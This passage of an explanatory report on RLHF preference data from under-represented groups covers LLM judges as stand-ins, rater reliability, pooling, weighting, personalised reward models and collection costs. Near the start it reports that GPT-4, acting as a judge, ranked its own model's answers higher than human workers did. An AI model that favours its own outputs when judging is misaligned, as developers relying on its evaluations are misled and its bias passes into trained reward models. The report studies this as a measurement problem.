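GPT-4 came close to the workers when comparing answers about health and finance, and was furthest from them when scoring answers about culture. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because the workers' figures measure agreement between individuals, while GPT-4's measure agreement with the combined judgment of three people, which is less noisy and so easier to match.

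Agreement also varied by language. On comparisons, it was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. In Hindi and Kannada, GPT-4 agreed with the workers at least as well as they agreed with each other. On single scores, agreement was lowest in Bengali and Odia.

GPT-4 and the workers disagreed in some consistent ways. When the workers had found invented content in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while the workers did so 53% of the time. Picking a winner isn't always a mistake, since one bad answer can be better than another, but Watts and colleagues looked at examples and found that a confident invention could mislead GPT-4 and that it sometimes chose between two gibberish answers. It also missed grammatical errors and ranked its own model's answers 1.4 places higher, on average, than the workers did. The workers tended to like friendly answers with everyday language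 and examples.

A model can get the overall ranking right and many individual comparisons wrong. In Marathi, GPT-4's ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 with the workers' ranking, which means it put about 91% of model pairs in the same order. Random errors cancel out when each model takes part in hundreds of comparisons, but a steady preference for one model's style does not, and a reward model trained on GPT-4's choices would learn that preference.

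Karya recruits in rural and marginalised communities, but the workers could all read their own language on a phone. Watts and colleagues collected no information on age, schooling or disability, so the results can't show whether GPT-4 agreed less with the workers who had less schooling. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models probably know these languages better, which is a good reason to repeat the test before relying on either result.

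### AI models in the role of a group member

A developer can also ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 60-year-old Gondi farmer who never went to school. *PARIKSHA* doesn't show how well this works, because GPT-4 followed written criteria in that study instead of answering as a particular person. ChildEval's imaginary children are a similar idea, but there are no real children to check them against.

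Researchers can test a model that answers for a group by giving the same comparisons to the model and to real members of each group, then reporting the error separately for each group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the health service's raters read Hindi well and 10% are Gondi speakers who read little. The average error across all raters could be low even if the model were often wrong about the Gondi speakers.

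| Group | People who chose the new style | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi readers | 55% | 58% | 3 points |
| Gondi speakers who read little | 40% | 58% | 18 points |

The model gave the same prediction for both groups and got the Gondi speakers' majority choice wrong. The average error, weighted by group size, still looks acceptable at 4.5 points.

The model's answers may also vary less than the group's. If 60% of a group prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer's Bradley–Terry score is 0.41 higher. A model that simulates 100 members of the group and chooses that answer 98 times matches the majority, but the gap in scores becomes 3.9. A reward model trained on those choices would learn an overwhelming preference where the group has a mild one. The collector should therefore compare how often the model and people choose each answer, as well as which answer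 the majority prefers.

### Stand-ins without direct answers to test them

Each of these tests needs answers from the people themselves, and those answers are scarce for the groups for which stand-ins are most tempting. If only 20 Gondi speakers have made the comparison in the table, the margin of error on their 40% is about 21 points, so the collector couldn't be sure that the model's 18-point error was real. With about 100 speakers, the margin would fall to 10 points.

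A stand-in that works for a group with plenty of data may not work for other groups. In *PARIKSHA*, the correlation between GPT-4's rankings and the workers', based on single scores, was 0.91 in Telugu but 0.43 in Bengali. A test in Telugu alone would have missed that GPT-4 put more than a quarter of the pairs of models in the wrong order in Bengali. Bengali is widely spoken, and models are trained on a great deal of Bengali text. There is even less reason to expect a result from Hindi to hold for a language with little written data, such as Gondi.

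The same problem arises within a group. The Gondi speakers who are easiest to reach are probably younger and know more Hindi, so a model that predicts their choices may not predict their grandparents' choices. And if an interpreter collected the answers used to test the model, the model could pass by matching the interpreter's habits.

There is no way around this without some direct answers, but the collector can make a few go further by asking about a random sample of the items. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs and picks the new style in 70% of them. Gondi speakers judge 100 of those pairs, chosen at random, with one person for each. They pick the new style in 60%, while the model picked it in 72% of the same pairs. The collector can correct the model's overall figure by the difference:

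Corrected share = 70% + (60% − 72%) = 58%

This removes the model's average bias but doesn't always make the estimate more precise. The 100 human answers alone have a margin of error of about 10 points. If the model and the person disagreed on 30 of the 100 pairs, the corrected figure has a margin of about 11 points, so the model's 1,000 judgments have added no precision. If they disagreed on only 15, the margin falls to about 8. A stand-in has to agree with people quite closely before it saves any work. The correction also applies only to the overall share and doesn't show which of the other 900 judgments are wrong.

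### A rule for using stand-ins

The rule depends on what the stand-in's answers will do:

| Use | When it is acceptable | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Screening items before people see them | The fault is one that knowledge can settle, such as a dangerous dose, gibberish or a mistranslation | Have people judge a random sample of the rejected items that are safe to show |
| Adding to human answers | Direct answers exist for the same group, language and kind of question, and the corrected estimate is more precise than the human answers alone | Test each group separately, and again when the model or topic changes |
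| Replacing human answers | Not for a group's preferences | Label any answers as the stand-in's own |

Screening is the safest use because people still make the final choice, but a screen can remove what a group wants without anyone noticing. A model might reject blunt answers as rude before any signer sees them. If people look at 60 randomly chosen rejects and would have wanted none of them, probably fewer than 5% of all rejects were mistakes. If they would have wanted several, the screen is filtering by taste, and the collector should turn it off.

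When stand-ins add to human answers, the records should show who or what gave each answer, so that someone can remove the stand-ins' answers if a larger sample later contradicts them.

When a group's choices are supposed to have authority, another person or a model shouldn't answer in the group's place, even if the predictions are excellent. For example, Deaf patients should decide for themselves whether an avatar may replace a human interpreter.

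Some people can't answer by any method, for example because they are too young or too ill. A parent's or carer's answer may then be the best available, and the collector should record it as the carer's judgment of what is good for that person. Likewise, a project with no direct answers from Gondi speakers should list their preferences as unknown, even if it has used a model to generate many answers for them.

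## Turning small and varied samples into training data

Hard-to-reach groups usually contribute only a few judgments, often in several formats, to a dataset that comes mostly from people who read and type. Whether those judgments affect the trained model depends on how many people judge each pair and how training combines them with everyone else's judgments.

### How many raters a comparison needs

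If one rater's reliability, measured as an intraclass correlation, is ρ, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

R_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In the listening experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, ρ was 0.312 and an average of 9.2 people rated each answer, so R_k is 2.87/3.56, or about 0.81. With an assumed ρ of 0.30 and only three raters, R_k is 0.56. By the usual convention, the first value is good (above 0.75) and the second is moderate (above 0.5).

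Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

To reach 0.75, a collector needs 7 raters if ρ is 0.30 and 17 if ρ is 0.15. The 0.312 figure comes from English speakers in the United States, so a collector should estimate ρ in a pilot with the target group.

Training doesn't require high reliability on every pair, because a reward model learns from patterns across many pairs. A collector with 900 judgments could use one on each of 900 pairs, which covers more kinds of answer than getting several judgments per pair but doesn't show where people disagree. A good compromise is to have several people rate each pair in a random subset and one person rate each of the rest.

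High reliability doesn't show that a group was well sampled. Suppose 80% of younger Gondi speakers and 40% of older ones prefer the health service's new style of answer. If there are equal numbers of each, the true figure is 60%. A collector who recruits only younger speakers, 100 of them, will find about 80%, with a margin of error of 8 points. Recruiting another 300 younger speakers would halve the margin but leave the 20-point error. The raters might even agree with each other more than a representative sample would, because the people who would have disagreed are missing.

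### What pooling does to a small group

Suppose most raters choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.7, while a smaller group chooses A with probability 0.1. If the smaller group supplies a share s of the comparisons, A wins 0.7 − 0.6s of the pooled choices. The majority choice flips to B only when s is more than one third.

| Group's share of comparisons | A's share of choices | A's lead in reward score |
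|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 67% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 |

The group's own choices would put A 2.20 behind B. In the ideal case, with a penalty of 1 for moving away from the starting model, training without the group multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by 2.3. Adding the group at 5% reduces this to 2.0, while training on the group's choices alone would divide the odds by nine. A company could therefore recruit signers until they made up 5% of its raters, several times their share of the world's population, and still end up with almost the same model. Coyne makes the same point about diverse pools of raters in general, warning that the reward model may not properly account for their diversity.

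In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) prove that an ordinary reward model, if flexible enough, reproduces the vote share for each pair in its training data. They also prove that when two groups disagree, the prediction is further from the smaller group's preference. In the 5% row above, the prediction is 3 percentage points from the majority's preference and 57 from the smaller group's. These losses can add up. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a person in the minority on formality, detail and style, who gets a model that suits them badly on all three.

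Pooling does less harm when the group's prompts differ from everyone else's. If only Gondi speakers ask questions in Gondi, they supply all the comparisons for those questions, and the reward model can learn their preferences separately. Pooling does more harm to people whose prompts look like everyone else's, such as a Deaf person who types in English.

### Weighting

The simplest remedy is to make some raters count for more. If a group is a share P of the population and S of the raters, each member gets a weight w = P/S. Training then minimises:

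Loss = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here L₁ is the average penalty on the first rater's comparisons, L₂ is the average for the second, and so on. Because each L is an average, a rater who completes 12 comparisons counts as much, before weighting, as one who completes 300.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested weighting by simulation. Half of the simulated population was quick to call a tweet offensive and half was slow to, but the slow half supplied two thirds of the labels. The weights were 0.75 for the slow half and 1.5 for the quick half. Because the second weight is twice the first, the researchers applied them by duplicating every label from the quick half. The trained model's predicted probabilities became about as accurate as those of a model trained on balanced data. Its accuracy on yes-or-no decisions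 hardly changed, and weighting gave no overall benefit for hate speech, which was rare in the data.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested weighting on chatbot preferences from PRISM. They used a lottery designed for citizens' assemblies to draw a panel of 145 raters who roughly matched American adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained one model on the panel's 5,737 preference pairs. They trained another on all 57,750 pairs and weighted each rater by their chance of being drawn. GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers to 3,000 questions about principles that a representative group of Americans had written. Against an unweighted model, the weighted model won 52.0% of the time and the panel's model won 61.8%.

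The large difference between the two methods is surprising, because the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. The researchers trained on only one panel, so chance may explain part of the difference. The seven traits didn't include disability, literacy or home language, so the study doesn't show whether weighting would help the groups that PRISM mostly missed.

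Weighting also makes estimates less precise. In the earlier audit example, the 2% of raters who read little each got a weight of 15. In a pool of 100 raters, two people would have that weight and the other 98 would each have a weight of about 0.71. Survey researchers estimate the effective number of raters as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 10,000/500, so the 100 raters give estimates about as precise as those from 20 equally weighted raters. If one of the two heavily weighted raters misunderstood the buttons, 15% of the total weight would be unreliable.

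Weighting also doesn't help a group that is a small minority among users. If the group that dislikes answer A is 20% of users, raising its weight from 5% to 20% lowers A's lead to 0.32, but A still wins.

### Adjusting for each rater's sensitivity

Another approach gives each rater a sensitivity β in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1 point higher, a rater with a β of 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 0.3 chooses it 57% of the time. Training can therefore allow for noisy raters without discarding them. However, Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey that a single β per rater is restrictive, since the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others.

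A more serious problem for small groups is that all raters still share the same scores, so a rater with different tastes looks unreliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) reports that some versions allow β to be negative, which means reading a rater's choices in reverse. This helps against saboteurs, but it would also reverse the choices of a group that sincerely disagreed.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, take a related approach that assumes every pair has one true preference. Their method repeats two steps:

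1. For each choice, it calculates a confidence of pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)). Here p is the model's current probability that the chosen answer is truly the preferred one, and η is the rater's estimated reliability.
2. It trains the model with each choice weighted by its confidence, then resets each rater's reliability to the average confidence in their choices.

The researchers trained a Llama 3 model on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human raters. Its win rate on an automatic test, adjusted for answer length, was 36.7% with ordinary direct preference optimization and 41.1% with this method.

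The pooling example shows how the method could fail. Suppose the model gives A a 67% chance, every rater starts with an estimated reliability of 0.90, and members of the smaller group choose B nine times out of ten. If the model's prediction stays fixed, successive updates lower their estimated reliability to 0.83, 0.73, 0.59 and then 0.45, at which point the method treats their choices as more likely wrong than right. The estimate would fall much less for people who agree with the majority on most other pairs.

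Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in MultiPref and another dataset, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error. RE-PO therefore probably corrects some real disagreement as if it were error. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to inconsistent raters, which similarly risks discounting the real preferences of people who find the format hard.

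People also use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models a person's rating as a slope times the reward score, plus an offset. With few ratings, a person's own slope is unreliable, so the method blends it with the average slope for everyone:

Slope used = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × average slope, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is how much slopes really vary between people, and V is the uncertainty in this person's slope. If V is four times τ², the person's own slope gets a weight of 20%. If V is a quarter of τ², it gets 80%. The method blends the offsets in the same way.

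On PRISM, the method reduced the typical error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3 on a 100-point scale. Its accuracy at predicting which of two answers people preferred stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scores almost never changes their order. The method could help with a child who gives everything top marks, but it won't change which answer a model ranks higher.

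### Letting people have different preferences

Personalised reward models allow people to disagree about which answer is better. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a common design in which everyone shares a few basic scores, s₁, s₂ and so on, but each person has their own weights:

r(answer, person) = w₁s₁(answer) + w₂s₂(answer) + …

Suppose one score is higher for answers that ask questions first, and another is higher for answers that give immediate advice. The new style of answer scores 2 and 0, and the old style scores 0 and 2. For a person whose weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the new style's weighted total is 0.8 higher, which gives it a 69% chance of being chosen. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, that chance is 23%. In practice, the scores are learned during training and may have no obvious meaning.

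Hidden-variable models estimate each person's tastes from past choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes two examples. VPL turns a person's history into a hidden variable that the reward model uses to score answers. PAL represents each person as an ideal point in a shared space of preferences.

Li, Lipton and Leqi trained a six-billion-parameter model on people's choices between summaries, and the personalised versions fitted individual preferences better than the non-personalised ones. Raj cites a 2026 test of how well reward models predict individual users' preferences, on which the best model scored 75.9%, so there is still a lot of room for improvement.

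Personalisation needs several choices from each person and a way to recognise that person later. In Li, Lipton and Leqi's system, new users get a generic profile, so someone from a group with little data may get much the same answers as they would without personalisation. A family sharing one phone could end up with a profile that suits none of them.

### Separate scores for each group

If the collector can't gather enough choices from each person, the developer can fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each group's comparisons. The uncertainty in a group's scores shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of comparisons, so a model trained on a group with 5% of the data has about 4.5 times the uncertainty of one trained on all of it.

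Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reduce this problem by learning basic scores from everyone's data and fitting only the weights separately for each group. They use these group scores with a max-min rule, which protects the worst-off group:

Choose the model with the largest value of min over groups (group's average score − penalty for moving away from the starting model)

Suppose one model scores 0.9 with the majority and 0.1 with a 5% minority, while another scores 0.6 and 0.5. Ignoring the penalty, the first model has the higher population average, 0.86 compared with about 0.60. The max-min rule selects the second because its lowest score is higher.

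The researchers tested separate and shared group scores on two tasks. The table shows the minority's average satisfaction, where higher is better.

| Minority's share | Film reviews, separate | Film reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

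Sharing helped most when the minority was very small. On the maths task, it did worse than separate scores when the minority's share was 15% or 20%. In another test with separate scores, the max-min rule brought the minority close to parity with the majority only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. All these preferences came from formulas, such as one that rewarded short answers, so real groups may have less in common.

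The rule also depends on comparing scores between groups. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores could change which group looks worst off without changing any predicted choice. Developers therefore need a common reference point. For example, they could set each group's average score for the starting model's answers to zero.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative that minimises the largest training loss of any group. However, a group with no real preference will have an average loss of at least 0.69 per comparison whatever the model does, so training could concentrate on a group it can't help. A better measure is minority regret, Xu and colleagues' term for the difference between a group's score under the best model for that group and its score under the model actually trained.

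### What a small sample can support

Suppose the health service has 480 choices from 40 Gondi speakers, 12 from each. It should first set aside the choices of about eight people to test whether a method predicts Gondi speakers' choices better than the pooled model does. This test can detect only a large improvement, because eight people's 96 choices give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points or more.

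| Method | Data it needs | With 40 Gondi speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Group labels and population shares | Practical if the 40 vary in age, sex and schooling |
| Rater sensitivity | A code for each rater and pairs that several people judge | Too little for each person, but enough for a rough estimate for each format |
| Personalised scores | Many choices per person and a way to recognise users | Possible only with basic scores from a larger dataset |
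| Group scores | Group labels and enough comparisons from the group | Worth trying with shared basic scores |
| Max-min rule | Reliable group scores with a common reference point | Only if the group scores pass the test |

If the pooled model predicts the group's choices well, these methods may all be unnecessary. If it doesn't, weighting is the easiest to try, but only group or personalised scores can give Gondi speakers and the majority different answers to the same question.

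### Combining text, audio and video

Each stored judgment should list the formats of the question, the answers and the reply separately. It should also record the language, the order of the answers, any helper's code and whether a tie was possible.

A developer could set a threshold for each format by dividing each gap between two ratings by the typical gap for that format. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, the typical gap was 20 points for audio and 34 for text, so a 17-point gap would count as 0.85 of a typical preference in audio and 0.5 in text. When raters called a tie, the average gap was under 4 points in both formats, so mainly the stronger preferences need rescaling.

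The developer should keep the original ratings, because a 17-point gap between two ratings can't be recovered from a record that only shows a choice of A or B. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each person's label instead of an average, and cite evidence that reward models can be better when trained on a combination of ratings, comparisons and descriptions than on one type alone.

Using a separate sensitivity (β) for each format can put two-button answers on a common scale, even though they have no gap to rescale. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that earlier researchers let sensitivity vary by type of feedback. If 73% of readers and 65% of listeners choose the same answer, the log-odds of that choice are 1.0 for readers and 0.62 for listeners, so if β is 1 for readers, it would be 0.62 for listeners.

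This works only if the people using each format are similar, ideally because the collector assigned formats at random. Otherwise, the lower figure could reflect weaker preferences rather than noisier answers.

Rescaling shouldn't hide real differences between formats. Readers and listeners sometimes preferred different answers to the same prompt, so a reward model should take the format as an input. The developer can then use the listeners' preferences for a voice assistant and the readers' for a text chatbot.

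### What group labels can reveal

Most of these methods require knowing who belongs to which group, and a label such as "signer" reveals a disability. Removing the label may not be enough, because signed video reveals the same thing, and a weight of 15 marks someone as a member of a rare group. In a small village, age and language could be enough to identify the person.

The collector should keep group labels in a separate file, linked to the choices only by random codes, and limit who can open it. A public release should leave out the weights and merge or remove categories with only a few people. Raters should be able to withhold their group label. The choices of those who do can still count with an ordinary weight, although this makes their group look smaller than it is.

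Labels can also lead to stereotyping. If 60% of signers prefer blunt answers, a chatbot that is blunt with every signer will be wrong for the other 40%. Sana and colleagues warn that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Raj found that six traits, including age, education and fluency in English, explained almost nothing about how individuals used the rating scale.

It is therefore better to ask users whether they want direct answers than to ask whether they are Deaf. Group scores can help developers decide which options to offer, and users can choose one without disclosing a disability.

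### A budget for 200 pairs

Suppose a collector wants nine people to judge each of 200 pairs, or 1,800 judgments in total. The times for text and audio are the averages from Broukhim and colleagues' study, and all raters earn $12 an hour, as they did in that study. An asterisk marks a figure that depends on an assumption.

| | Text online | Audio online | Interviewer-led audio |
|---|---|---|---|
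| Time per judgment | 79 seconds | 136 seconds | 240 seconds* |
| Rater hours | 39.5 | 68 | 157.5* |
| Rater pay | $474 | $816 | $1,890* |
| Interviewer hours | 0 | 0 | 195* |
| Interviewer pay | $0 | $0 | $3,900* |
| Preparing the recordings | $0 | $267* | $1,333* |
| **Total** | **$474** | **$1,083*** | **$7,123*** |
| Cost per judgment | $0.26 | $0.60* | $3.96* |

The assumptions are:

- Interviewers and the staff who prepare recordings earn $20 an hour.
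- Each interviewer-led visit covers 12 judgments, so there are 150 visits. Each also needs 15 minutes of explanation, for which the rater is paid, and 15 minutes of travel for the interviewer.
- Checking a computer-generated recording takes two minutes. Translating, recording and checking an answer in an unwritten language takes ten.

The totals leave out recruitment, platform fees, transport, equipment and payments to community organisations. Signed video would also need filming and perhaps Deaf interviewers, so its cost could be quite different.

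Interviewer-led collection costs about 15 times as much as text in this example, and interviewers' pay makes up more than half of the interviewer-led cost. Using three raters per pair instead of nine would reduce that cost to about $3,263, but if ρ is 0.30, the reliability of the average rating would fall from 0.79 to 0.56. Halving the number of pairs would save a similar amount and keep the higher reliability, though the pairs would cover fewer topics.

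Some people can't complete the cheapest method, so a collector can save interviewers for those who need them and offer the online versions to everyone else. Even the full interviewer-led budget is about one-seventieth of the $500,000 that Lambert gives as the price of a small commercial data contract.
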